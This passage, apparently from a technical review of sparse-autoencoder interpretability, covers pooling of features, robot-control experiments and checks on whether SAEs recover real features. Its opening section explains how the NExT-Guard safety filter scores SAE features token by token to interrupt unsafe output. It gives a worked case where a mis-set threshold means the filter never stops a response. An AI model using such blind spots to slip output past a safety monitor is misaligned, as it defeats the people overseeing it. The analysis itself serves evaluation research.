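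Their training examples have one label per conversation, not per token. For each conversation, they took every feature's maximum. They then scored feature j by how well this maximum separated unsafe conversations from safe ones:

```
s_j = (average if unsafe − average if safe) / (spread if unsafe + spread if safe)
```

Here the spread is the standard deviation. They typically kept the 32 features with the highest scores. While the model writes, the filter doesn't pool over tokens at all. At each token t, it computes a weighted sum of the selected features' current values, z_j(t), and interrupts the model if the sum exceeds a threshold:

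```
c_t = sum over selected features of s_j × z_j(t)
```

On a finished response, stopping at the first token whose combined score c_t exceeds the threshold gives the same result as comparing the largest c_t with the threshold. The filter is therefore still equivalent to maximum pooling, but of the combined score instead of each feature separately. This difference affects the choice of threshold. Suppose two selected features each have a weight of 1 and take the values (8, 0) at one token and (0, 8) at another. Pooling each feature first gives 8 + 8 = 16, but the combined score never exceeds 8. With a threshold of 10, chosen from the pooled features, the filter would never stop this response.

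Fang and colleagues report that NExT-Guard achieved an average F1 of 90.8 (out of 100) for detecting unsafe prompts and 84.3 for unsafe responses. The best competing filters that also work token by token scored 84.4 and 77.0. The advantage on responses comes almost entirely from one of three benchmarks, SafeRLHF, where NExT-Guard scored 88.8 and the strongest competitor 63.7. NExT-Guard was 3.4 points behind that competitor on BeaverTails and 0.2 ahead on Aegis 2.0. These scores measure the complete system, including its features, weights and threshold, so we can't tell from them how much maximum pooling contributed.

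The filter is also more likely to stop longer responses, because each additional token is another chance to cross the threshold. A threshold that rarely stops safe responses of 50 tokens may stop many safe responses of 2,000 tokens.

### Dictionaries trained on longer spans

Instead of pooling the codes of an ordinary SAE, a researcher can train a dictionary on pooled activations from the start. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, did this with chunks, which are runs of 32 to 512 consecutive tokens. They averaged a model's activations over each chunk and trained three kinds of dictionary on the averages:

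- Mean-Chunk encodes a chunk's average activation and reconstructs the same average.
- Cross-Chunk encodes one chunk's average and predicts the average of a neighbouring chunk from the same document.
- Joint-Chunk does both, with separate predictions from one shared code.

The model processed neighbouring chunks separately, so the activations of one contained no information from the other. Cross-Chunk can therefore predict one chunk from its neighbour only by using what the two passages have in common, such as their subject. Like a transcoder, it has a target that differs from its input.

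For comparison, Wang and colleagues trained two ordinary token-level SAEs: a BatchTopK SAE and a "Temporal" SAE, which encourages neighbouring tokens to have similar codes. All the dictionaries had 65,536 features and were trained on the same layer of Qwen3.5-9B, using the same billion tokens.

| Test | Best chunk-level result | Token-level result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sampled features with a stable meaning beyond surface wording | 34.8% (Mean-Chunk) | 17.2% (BatchTopK) |
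| Finding another passage from the same document | 77.0% (Cross-Chunk) | 64.1% (Temporal) |
| Detecting backtracking without words such as "wait" | 66% (Mean-Chunk) | under 5% (both) |

In the search test, the correct passage had to rank among the top five of 749 candidates, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The researchers chose pairs of passages with few words in common and gave all the candidates the same length, which rules out shared vocabulary and similar length as explanations for the result.

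The backtracking test addresses the problem that Ma and colleagues found. The researchers chose one feature for each kind of reasoning, fixed its detection threshold, and rewrote passages to remove the typical words while keeping the change of plan. Mean-Chunk's feature still detected two-thirds of the rewritten passages. The Temporal SAE depends more on wording, but it had the best overall detection rate across the five kinds of reasoning in the original passages, which kept those words, so that result alone would favor it.

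The paper also tested passages that keep the typical words but contain no reasoning. Its combined score averages the detection rate on reasoning without those words and the rejection rate on passages with the words but no reasoning. A feature that never fires would score 50%, because it detects nothing and rejects everything. BatchTopK scored 46.6% and Temporal 25.9%, both below that baseline. Three versions of Joint-Chunk scored between 59.2% and 64.0%, which is clearly better but far from reliable.

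The search results can't show whether the improvement comes from averaging before encoding or from training on averages. The researchers encoded every token and then averaged the codes for the token-level SAEs, but averaged before encoding for the chunk-level SAEs. The codes also differ greatly in sparsity. A chunk-level code has about 128 active features, while the average of token-level codes over a 32-token chunk can have up to 4,096, because each token has about 128. The many weakly active features in the averaged codes could explain part of the difference in search results. Keeping only the 128 strongest features after averaging would test this.

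Mean-Chunk explained 93.8% of the variance in its target, but this isn't comparable with the R² of a token-level SAE. The target is an average over tokens, so the dictionary never has to reconstruct the differences between them. That is acceptable when a researcher only reads the features, but it matters much more when activations reconstructed from a pooled code are fed back into the model.

### Checks on a pooled result

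Researchers should choose the pooling rule to suit their question before they see any results. If someone tried six rules and reported the best one, and each rule had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be 26%. The real figure is lower because the rules use the same codes, but it is still above 5%. If no rule is clearly right for the question, researchers can choose one using a separate set of texts.

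Results under the other pooling rules are still worth reporting. If a feature separates two groups of texts under the maximum but not under the mean, a few strong tokens probably account for the difference. The researcher can look up those tokens, remove them and pool again. If the feature separates the groups under every rule, the conclusion doesn't depend on the choice of rule, though it could still depend on vocabulary. The researcher can test for this by inserting the feature's strongest tokens into unrelated texts.

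Special tokens need to be masked before pooling. In most language models, the first token can't receive information from later ones, so if every text starts with the same token, each feature has the same value at that token in every text. If a feature's value there is 50 and it never exceeds 10 elsewhere, max pooling returns 50 for every text. Mean pooling gives that token more weight in shorter texts, so the result partly depends on text length. Last-token pooling has to use each text's last real token, because the final position in a padded batch may be padding.

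To control for length directly, a researcher can cut all texts to the same number of tokens or compare only texts of similar length. Training a classifier on token count alone is also a useful check. If toxic posts in a dataset are usually shorter than harmless ones, this classifier will beat chance, and a sum-pooled feature may also be predicting toxicity from length.

A fair comparison uses the same pooling, tokens and amount of tuning for the raw activations as for the SAE features. If the raw activations then do equally well, the SAE hasn't improved the prediction, though it may still help a researcher see which features the classifier uses.

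## What happens when a pooled reconstruction is written back into the model?

A pooled code can be enough to classify a text, but a running model needs a vector at every position. To write a pooled reconstruction back, a researcher has to copy one decoded vector to all the positions that went into the average:

```
m    = (h_1 + … + h_n) / n       average the activations over n positions
m̂    = decode(encode(m))         reconstruct the average
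h′_t = m̂   for every t           copy the result to every position
```

Suppose two tokens have the activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Their average is (0, 0), and a dictionary that returns (0, 0) has reconstructed it perfectly. Writing (0, 0) back to both positions gives later layers the same vector for two tokens whose activations were opposites. A better dictionary can't fix this, because averaging removed the difference before the encoder ran. Averaging the codes instead of the activations doesn't help either, because decoding the average code gives the average of the separate reconstructions, which is again one vector for all positions.

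### What a score on averages leaves out

Let h_it be the activation at position t of example i, where an example might be one passage of text or one moment in a robot's task. Let m_i be the average over that example's positions and m the average over everything. If all examples have the same number of positions, the total variance splits exactly into two parts:

```
average of ‖h_it − m‖²  =  average of ‖m_i − m‖²  +  average of ‖h_it − m_i‖²
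total variance          =  B (between examples)   +  W (between positions)
```

A pooled dictionary learns only from the averages m_i, so its R² depends only on B and on its squared error E against those averages. Copying the reconstruction to every position adds all of W to the error:

```
R² on the averages  =  1 − E/B
R² on the tokens    =  1 − (E + W)/(B + W)
                    =  (R² on the averages) × B/(B + W)
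```

Here are three made-up cases in which the dictionary has the same score on the averages:

| B | W | R² on the averages | R² on the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1 | 95% | 94% |
| 50 | 50 | 95% | 47.5% |
| 20 | 80 | 95% | 19% |

A reconstruction can therefore have a high R² on the averages and still lose almost everything that distinguishes one position from another. But later layers may not use those differences, so a large W doesn't prove that the model will fail, and we have to run it to find out.

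### Five robot-control models

Grant and colleagues did this with five robot-control models on the LIBERO benchmark. Four of them, π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT, X-VLA and SmolVLA, also appear in their other experiments. The fifth is GR00T N1.5, a 3-billion-parameter model for humanoid robots. All five predict a chunk of upcoming movements at once, using a block of positions called action tokens. π0.5 has 50 action tokens, one for each movement in the chunk.

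For each layer, the researchers trained one SAE on individual action tokens and another on the average over the action tokens. Both kinds learned from the same activations, recorded in successful episodes, and had the same dictionary size, the same training schedule and 64 active features. The researchers then ran the robot with one layer's activations replaced by reconstructions. These are the success rates, averaged over layers and task suites:

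| Model | No SAE | Per-token SAE | Mean-pooled SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 (action expert) | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |
| SmolVLA (action expert) | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 (action transformer) | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |

Pooling nearly always made π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT fail. It made little difference to SmolVLA and GR00T, and X-VLA did much better with pooled reconstructions than with per-token ones.

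The pooled SAEs for π0.5 had an R² above 0.95, presumably measured against the averages they were trained to reproduce. The robot still failed in about 97% of episodes. Grant and colleagues attribute this to averaging, which they say merges action tokens that represent different phases of a movement, such as approaching an object and handling it, into one vector.

The GR00T comparison may be less favourable to the SAEs than it looks. For one of GR00T's four task suites, the paper reports only a baseline, because the public version of the model performs poorly there. If the SAE runs cover only the other three suites, the matching baseline is 88.8%. The drops would then be 8.8 points for per-token SAEs and 6.2 for pooled ones, instead of 3.9 and 1.3.

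### Sparsity, seeds and training data

A pooled dictionary might fail simply because 64 features are too few or because one training run went badly. Grant and colleagues checked this for π0.5 by training further SAEs with 32 and 128 active features at layers 5 and 11. They tested each combination of layer, sparsity and task suite in 30 episodes. Adding up their counts for each sparsity level gives:

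| Active features | No SAE | Per-token SAE | Mean-pooled SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 210/240 (88%) | 109/240 (45%) | 3/240 (1%) |
| 128 | 206/240 (86%) | 205/240 (85%) | 10/240 (4%) |

With 128 features, the per-token SAEs did as well as the unmodified model, while the pooled ones still failed almost every time. The variance formula predicts this if the robot depends on differences between positions, because more features reduce E, the error on the average, but can't reduce W.

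The result also held for three random seeds. At layer 5, success was 80.0% with per-token SAEs and 20.0% with pooled ones, and at layer 11 it was 86.7% and 6.7%. Training on a quarter, half or all of the data left per-token success at 78% to 92% and pooled success at 0% to 26%. So the failure of pooling in the π0.5 action expert is well established. The researchers ran these checks only on π0.5, so the results for the other models have less support.

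### Different results within one model

Grant and colleagues conclude that the right kind of pooling depends on the architecture. An earlier draft based this conclusion on three models (π0.5, X-VLA and SmolVLA). The current version adds OpenVLA-OFT and GR00T, and its abstract specifies that the finding applies to replacement write-back.

The effect of pooling also varies by layer within a single model. π0.5 combines its action expert with PaliGemma, a vision-language model that processes the images and the instruction. With pooled reconstructions in PaliGemma, the robot failed every time at layers 0 to 12 and succeeded 5% of the time at layer 13. At layers 14 to 17, it succeeded 60% to 85% of the time, compared with 87.5% without an SAE.

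The researchers suggest that PaliGemma's late activations encode the scene and the goal in much the same way at every position. Alternatively, the late layers may have little influence on the robot's movements. π0.5 tolerates ablation of late layers, and in a separate experiment, edits to the instruction worked at PaliGemma's layers 2 and 5 but not at 9 and 13. Measuring W at layers 14 to 17 would test the first explanation. Overwriting the activations at those layers with a fixed vector would test the second, because success would stay high if later computations hardly use them.

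The steering experiments show a similar split in X-VLA and GR00T. As in their SmolVLA experiment, Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with filler, then tried to restore the goal by changing activations in the part of the model that processes language. At each position, they added the average difference between activations under the true instruction and under the filler. Next, they repeated the edit with each kind of SAE in place:

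| Version of the edit | X-VLA, layer 0 | GR00T, layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate difference at each position, no SAE | 50/90 | 93/100 |
| Per-token SAE | 54/90 | 88/100 |
| Difference averaged over positions, no SAE | 14/90 | 24/100 |
| Mean-pooled SAE applied at each position | 13/90 | 17/100 |
| Mean-pooled SAE with the averaged difference | 2/90 | 10/100 |
| Random direction of the same size | 3/90 | 10/100 |

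Apart from SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T seemed to tolerate pooling best in the main comparison, but they lost most or all of the steering effect when the researchers pooled the instruction signal. Averaging caused most of this loss even without an SAE. The pooled dictionary also performed badly when the researchers applied it to each position separately, which suggests it hadn't learned to represent the position-specific part of the signal.

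The architecture alone therefore can't determine whether pooling is safe. Grant and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion of the steering results that the choice also depends on which signal the SAE has to keep.

### Codes that become too similar over time

The researchers also tested a third kind of SAE, which they call temporal-contrastive. It encodes each action token separately, but its training adds a term that rewards similar codes at consecutive moments in an episode. The idea comes from the Temporal SAE for language models.

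In a check at layer 8, the cosine similarity between consecutive codes rose from 0.857 with the ordinary per-token SAE to 0.997. For codes of equal length, this means that the squared distance between them fell from about 29% of their squared length to 0.6%. Grant and colleagues argue that the codes lose the information about the phase of the movement that the robot needs. Success fell in all five models:

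| Model | Success, per-token | Success, contrastive | Error, per-token | Error, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 81.3% | 71.5% | 0.018 | 0.026 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 80.1% | 46.2% | 0.072 | 0.342 |
| X-VLA | 50.6% | 23.5% | 0.008 | 0.015 |
| SmolVLA | 67.2% | 35.1% | 0.002 | 0.108 |
| GR00T | 80.0% | 76.2% | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The errors in the table are squared errors divided by the variance. For OpenVLA-OFT and SmolVLA, the contrastive SAEs reconstructed activations much less accurately, which may be enough to explain the lower success. OpenVLA-OFT also had far less training data for this method than the other models. GR00T is the clearest case because its success dropped even though its reconstruction error fell slightly, but the drop was only 3.8 points.

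R² can stay high here even when the dictionary loses many of the differences between consecutive moments in an episode. The reason is much the same as with pooling: consecutive moments are similar, so the differences between them are a small part of the total variance. The researchers tried only one weight for the extra term, and a smaller one might smooth the codes without making them nearly identical.

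### SmolVLA's hook

SmolVLA's insensitivity to pooling is hard to compare with the other results because the researchers hooked its MLP output, while in the other four models they replaced the full residual stream. Suppose two action tokens have `resid_mid` values of (5, 0) and (−5, 0), and the MLP adds (1, 0) to the first and (−1, 0) to the second. Pooling the MLP outputs gives (0, 0), so the residual streams end up as (5, 0) and (−5, 0) instead of (6, 0) and (−6, 0). Pooling the full streams would make both (0, 0).

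In Grant and colleagues' results, SmolVLA's success rate still averages about 57% across the four suites when a single expert layer's MLP output is set to zero, compared with 67% normally. An intervention at this hook that does no worse than zeroing therefore lowers the average success rate by at most about 10 percentage points.

Changing the activations at this hook can affect performance, since the contrastive SAEs lowered success to 35.1% at the same location. So the result shows that pooled MLP outputs are an adequate substitute for the real ones in SmolVLA, but not that the action tokens are interchangeable, because the residual stream still carried the differences between them.

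### The high score for X-VLA

Grant and colleagues suggest that X-VLA's result occurs because its activations hardly vary between action tokens. X-VLA's per-token SAEs had an average squared error of 0.8% of the variance. A pooled reconstruction copied to every position has an error of at least W/(B + W), the share of the variance due to differences between positions. It can therefore be closer to the original activations than the per-token reconstruction only if that share is below 0.8%.

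If they account for more, the pooled reconstruction is further from the original activations but still gives 30 points more success. That is possible because the direction of an error matters as well as its size. Per-token errors also differ between positions, which might make successive movements jerky, whereas a pooled error is the same at every position. The paper doesn't report the variance between positions for any of the five models, so this explanation is untested.

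Pooling should fail at least at the last layer if a model's output step treats every position alike, because identical vectors at all the action tokens would then give identical outputs. X-VLA and GR00T, like π0.5, generate movements by refining random noise in steps. The noise differs between action tokens, so each token needs its own correction. A pooled reconstruction at the last layer would give them all the same correction, and much of the noise should remain. An average of 80.4% over 24 layers could still include a few failing layers, and X-VLA's layer-by-layer results would show whether there are any.

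### Two sets of figures for replacement write-back

An appendix to the same paper gives very different success rates for pooled reconstructions. It compares the two ways to write back in what it calls single matched cells, where a cell is one experimental setting, such as one layer and one task suite:

| Model | Average in the main comparison | Single cell, replacement write-back | Same cell, residual write-back |
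|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7.3% | 0.0% | 73.3% |
| GR00T | 82.6% | 2.0% | 82.0% |
| X-VLA | 80.4% | 3.3% | 100.0% |

According to the main text, all the pooled averages also come from replacement write-back. This is consistent with the OpenVLA-OFT results, where pooling fails in both columns. For X-VLA and GR00T, however, the same method appears to work well in the averages but fail almost completely in the appendix.

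The figures could all be correct if the appendix happened to use unusual cells. X-VLA's average covers 96 cells (24 layers in each of four suites), so one collapsed cell would lower it by only about 1 point. The X-VLA cell in the appendix also seems to come from a separate run. The main comparison has 4,800 episodes, or 50 per cell if they were spread evenly, and a rate of 3.3% is possible with one success in 30 episodes but not with any whole number of successes in 50.

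Even if the single cells are unusual, that wouldn't explain why the researchers write in the appendix that residual write-back makes the collapse under pooling disappear in X-VLA and GR00T, whose averages show no collapse. They may have computed some of the averages with a different write-back from the one they describe, or the code may have differed between the two experiments. The current version of the paper doesn't identify the layers or suites behind the single cells, so the conflict remains unresolved, and the claim that X-VLA and GR00T tolerate pooled replacement is much less secure than the claim that π0.5 doesn't.

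Outside researchers can't easily check the GR00T figure because the public GR00T files in *Action Atlas* (2026), the collection released with the study, include 32 per-token SAEs but no pooled ones.

### Is the higher success a rescue?

Without an edit, residual write-back returns the original activations, so success would return to the baseline with any dictionary. The appendix describes the procedure as adding "the SAE edit" to the original activations, but doesn't specify an edit. The jump from 3.3% to 100% therefore may not show that residual write-back fixes pooled SAEs.

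The 100% for X-VLA and 82.0% for GR00T are close to those models' average baselines, as expected if nothing had been edited. The 73.3% for OpenVLA-OFT is well below its average baseline of 95.4%, which suggests something did change, unless that cell had an unusually low baseline.

A different procedure would also fit the paper's description. It replaces the average and keeps each token's difference from it:

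```
h′_t = m̂ + (h_t − m)
```

If the tokens are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the dictionary reconstructs their average, (0, 0), as (0.1, 0), this method gives (1.1, 0) and (−0.9, 0). The tokens remain distinct, and the only error is the dictionary's error on the average. If Grant and colleagues used this method, their results would show that the pooled dictionaries represent the average well enough for the robot to succeed. They wouldn't show that a pooled reconstruction can replace the activations, because the differences between positions came from the original model.

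The appendix also claims, incorrectly, that the choice of write-back makes no difference to per-token SAEs because they involve no pooling. With no edit, residual write-back would return X-VLA to its baseline success rate of 95.2%, whereas replacing its activations with per-token reconstructions lowered success to 50.6%. An improvement counts as a rescue only if residual write-back outperforms replacement write-back with the same known, non-zero edit.

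### Experiments that would separate the explanations

A fair comparison of the five models would use the same hook and the same write-back for all of them. This is possible for SmolVLA too, because Grant and colleagues already edited its full residual stream with a pair of hooks in their steering experiments. The comparison would also include, for each layer, both success and the variance between positions. If architecture matters mainly because it determines how much action tokens differ, layers with a small W should tolerate pooling in every model, and layers with a large W should usually fail to.

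W should be measured in the same form that the SAE receives. In the main comparison, Grant and colleagues normalised each position separately. If this included subtracting each position's average, and the code added that average back after decoding, then the pooled reconstruction kept any pattern that was the same in every example. For instance, if the first action token is always (1, 0) above the average across positions and the last is always (1, 0) below it, adding back each position's average would restore this difference, and pooling would lose only departures from it.

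Running each model with the following vectors would also separate the effect of pooling from the effect of the dictionary:

| Vector written at position t | Differences between positions | Dictionary error |
|---|---|---|
| Original activation, h_t | kept | none |
| Per-token reconstruction, ĥ_t | mostly kept | at each token |
| True average, m | lost | none |
| Pooled reconstruction, m̂ | lost | in the average |
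| m̂ + (h_t − m) | kept | in the average |

Writing the true average to every position is the most useful of these controls, and it doesn't need an SAE. If the robot fails with the true average, averaging alone is enough to explain the failure. If it succeeds with the true average but fails with the pooled reconstruction, the dictionary caused the failure.

Comparing different studies of one model requires the same care. *event-sae-openpi-libero*, a set of SAEs for π0.5 from another project, hooks the residual stream after each block, as Grant and colleagues do. However, its documentation describes a "residual-preserving intervention", which implies that it keeps the reconstruction error. A successful edit with those SAEs wouldn't contradict the failure of pooled replacement in Grant and colleagues' experiments.

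### What carries over to language models

The variance formula applies to any model, but we can't use the robot success rates to predict how a language model would perform. A language model usually has to predict a different next token at each position. If every position has the same vector after the last block, the model gives the same next-token probabilities everywhere, because the remaining normalisation and output steps process each position separately. In a passage of 100 tokens where the most common token appears six times, the model's top prediction can be right at most about 6% of the time. Replacing an earlier layer might do less harm, because attention can still use the order of the tokens and earlier information stored at other layers.

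Pooling can also make a language model's predictions look better than they should. The average over a whole passage includes later tokens, so copying it to an early position gives the model information about the tokens it is supposed to predict. A researcher measuring cross-entropy loss would have to average only over the tokens up to each position. That prevents the leak, but the most recent token still contributes only 1/500 of the average at position 500.

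The variance formula also shows that the 93.8% Wang and colleagues report for their Mean-Chunk dictionary would guarantee little here. If 10% of the token variance lay between chunks and 90% within them, copying the reconstruction to every token would give an R² of only about 9%.

Their work also reports that Mean-Chunk steered most strongly of the dictionaries compared. A pooled dictionary can be useful for steering if the researcher adds a feature's direction to the existing activations. Adding (0, 1) to the token activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0) gives (1, 1) and (−1, 1), which still differ by as much as before. Successful steering therefore doesn't imply that the pooled reconstruction could replace the token activations.

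## What does a good reconstruction not show?

A dictionary can have a high R² and barely change the model's output, yet its features can still mislead. Researchers who use one may be making any of four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| The dictionary reproduces the activation. | R², cosine similarity, norm ratio |
| The altered model behaves like the original. | rise in loss, KL divergence |
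| The features match real structure in the activations. | recovery of known features, agreement between training runs, labels that predict when a feature fires on new text |
| A feature plays the role claimed for it. | controlled edits, and tests of other routes to the same effect |

Fidelity measures depend only on the decoded sum, while claims about features concern its separate terms. Many sets of terms can add up to the same vector. Suppose a dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), and the activation is (1.4, 0.2). Features 3 and 4, each with a value of 1, reconstruct it exactly. So do features 1 and 2, with values of 1.4 and 0.2. Both codes have two active features, so they have the same L0 as well as the same error. Nelson and colleagues prove more generally that, for some dictionaries, a second encoder can give different codes while using no more active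 features and meeting the same limit on reconstruction error.

The sparsity penalty can even favour the wrong features. Suppose a model represents "animal" as (1, 0) and "dog" as (0, 1), so a text about cats gives (1, 0) and a text about dogs gives (1, 1). With the true features, the dog text needs two active features and has an L1 penalty of 2. With a dictionary of the directions (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), the dog text needs only one active feature and has a penalty of about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct both activations perfectly. But the second dictionary's "animal" feature doesn't activate on texts about dogs, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't treat dogs as animals.

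### Recovering known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers use artificial activations to test whether SAEs recover the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 random feature directions, with about 20 active in each vector. They trained four kinds of SAE: TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, which learns nested groups of features. All four had the correct dictionary size and a target L0 of 20.

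When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three SAEs reached an R² of about 0.67 but recovered almost none. BatchTopK had a close match (a cosine similarity above 0.8) for only 3 of the 3,200 features. Since TopK succeeded, the data contained enough information to find the features, so a lack of information doesn't explain why the other SAEs failed.

In a more realistic version, the most common features fired on about 6% of samples and the rarest on about 3 in a million. All four SAEs had an R² of 0.71. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. The frequencies partly explain why R² doesn't reflect how many features were recovered. The most common 9% of features produce about 59% of all the activity, so a dictionary can miss most of the rest without lowering R² much.

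Rarity can't explain the failures when all features were equally common. In that case, the encoder's ability to choose different directions for each activation probably matters more. In 100 dimensions, a fixed set of 20 random directions captures on average only 20% of a random vector's squared length. An encoder that can choose 20 directions from 3,200 for each activation can capture much more, even if none of them is a true feature. Korznikov and colleagues suggest a similar mechanism for real activations but don't claim to have confirmed it.

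Plascencia (2026, *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*) looked for merging of the "animal" and "dog" kind in artificial data where some features fire only together with others. None of 200 training runs recovered the full dictionary, but none merged the features either. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, even though the median cosine similarity between a true feature and its closest match was only 0.5 to 0.7 and the codes had about ten times too many active features. The merged dictionary may be the best solution to the training objective, but training does not necessarily find it.

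### Do the artificial data resemble real activations?

Features in the Korznikov data fire independently, whereas those in a language model surely don't. Korznikov et al. argue that correlations would only make recovery harder. *SynthSAEBench*, a larger benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, offers a partial check. It has 16,384 features, some of which can fire only when a broader feature does. The paper describes common synthetic tests as too small and unrealistic to be meaningful, and presents its own as a lower bound. A design that fails the benchmark has a problem, but passing is weak evidence that it works on real models.

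Korznikov and colleagues repeated their test on this benchmark with 100 active features. The average cosine similarity between each true feature and its best match was 0.83 for TopK and 0.38 to 0.50 for the others, even though the others still had an R² of 0.84 to 0.89. So the gap between reconstruction and recovery also appears outside their own data, but its size depends on the training setup and the scoring method. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the same benchmark with its recommended settings and got average similarities of 0.56 to 0.79, although this score pairs features one to one and so isn't directly comparable.

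TopK's success may also depend on knowing the right k, which is unknown for a real model. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe another synthetic experiment in which TopK's recovery fell from 98.4% at k = 20 to 23.4% at k = 50.

### Dictionaries with random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with versions whose features couldn't fully adapt to the data. They made three such baselines:

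- Frozen decoder: the feature directions stay at random values, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- Soft-frozen decoder: each direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- Frozen encoder: the encoder directions stay random, so chance largely determines which texts activate a feature. The thresholds and decoder still learn.

If the usual scores measure whether an SAE has learned real features, the trained version should win easily. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 features and an L0 of 160, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

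| Dictionary | R² | Probing, 1 feature | Probing, 5 features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Probing measures how accurately a classifier can detect a concept from one or five features, where 0.5 is chance. Editing is measured with RAVEL, which tests whether one fact about an entity, such as the country a city is in, can be changed without changing others. In a separate test of interpretability, one language model wrote a label for each feature and another used the label to predict which texts activated the feature. The trained SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88.

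The paper's conclusion that the baselines match trained SAEs is too strong, because its headline comparison uses the best baseline for each score. The soft-frozen decoder does best on editing but falls well behind on probing with five features, while the frozen decoder does best on probing but is much worse at editing. Across all the models and layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on R², 21 of 30 on single-feature probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

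The soft-frozen decoder is also only partly random, so it could learn a lot about real features without matching any of them closely. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a real feature, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A stricter limit of 0.95 still allows a similarity of 0.31, and at that setting the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68.

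Some of the editing comparisons provide no evidence about features, because an edit that does nothing can score about 0.5. The editing score averages success at changing the target with success at leaving other facts alone. At layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B, every version, trained or not, scored between 0.49 and 0.51. In Llama 3 8B, one frozen-decoder SAE had an R² of zero and performed at chance on probing, yet scored 0.485 on editing, against 0.527 for the trained SAE.

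A good score on one of these tests doesn't by itself show that an SAE has learned the right features, because a dictionary with a random half can sometimes score nearly as well. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the evaluations, not a verdict on SAEs. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design and reporting the difference between the design and the baselines on each score. They didn't test transcoders.

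A completely random dictionary is easier to detect. Chanin tested one with the same L0 as a Gemma Scope SAE, and it scored lower than the SAE on probing (0.74 against 0.86), automated interpretability (0.69 against 0.79) and RAVEL (0.29 against 0.70). He also shuffled the SAE's decoder so that each feature wrote another feature's direction. The shuffled SAE's RAVEL score fell sharply, but its probing and interpretability scores didn't change, because those tests use only the encoder. A good label for when a feature fires is therefore no evidence about what its decoder direction does.

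Another control randomises the language model's weights and trains the SAE normally. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found similar interpretability scores for transformers with trained and random weights. The 2026 version, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, reports this for many, but not all, of the settings tested. A random transformer still receives real text, so its activations may contain features for particular words. Such features can be real and easy to label without reflecting anything the model learned.

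### Agreement between training runs

If an SAE finds features that really exist, two SAEs trained from different random seeds should find mostly the same ones. A common measure takes each feature in one dictionary, finds the most similar direction in the other, and averages:

```
agreement = average over i of  max over j of  cos(a_i, b_j)
```

Even random dictionaries get a positive score, because the best of many random matches is usually much closer than a typical one. In 128 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.09 in absolute value, but the best of 1,000 averages about 0.28. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Liu, ICML 2026) derives this random baseline mathematically, and its predictions came within 0.03% of the measured values for 128 to 1,024 dimensions.

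Liu trained SAEs with different random seeds on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. The reconstruction error stopped improving by epoch 20, but at that point the SAEs' dictionaries agreed no more than random ones. Agreement then rose for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, or 2.44 times the random baseline. Stopping training when the error levelled off would have produced a dictionary whose directions depended almost entirely on the seed.

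In Pythia-410M, a larger language model, agreement between dictionaries reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random baseline after enough training. The small transformer could not have reached that ratio, because its baseline is about 0.30 and even identical dictionaries would score only 3.3 times random. The baseline is lower in more dimensions, so Pythia-410M's higher ratio doesn't show that its dictionaries agreed more.

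High agreement can also be temporary. When Liu reset features that had stopped firing, agreement jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10 but later fell below the level seen without resets. The related ICML paper *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* found that longer training raised agreement between decoder directions, but agreement on when features fire lagged behind. It recommends reporting both kinds of agreement, along with reconstruction and a test on known features or a practical task.

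The amount of data matters as well as the number of passes. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. They paired features one to one, separately for encoder and decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if both pairings chose the same partner and both cosine similarities were above 0.7. For BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B:

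| Training tokens | Both pairings choose the same partner | Shared |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million tokens. The looser measure of agreement does not reliably show whether two features have the same meaning. In one pair with medium similarity, the feature from the smaller run responded to medical topics, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code.

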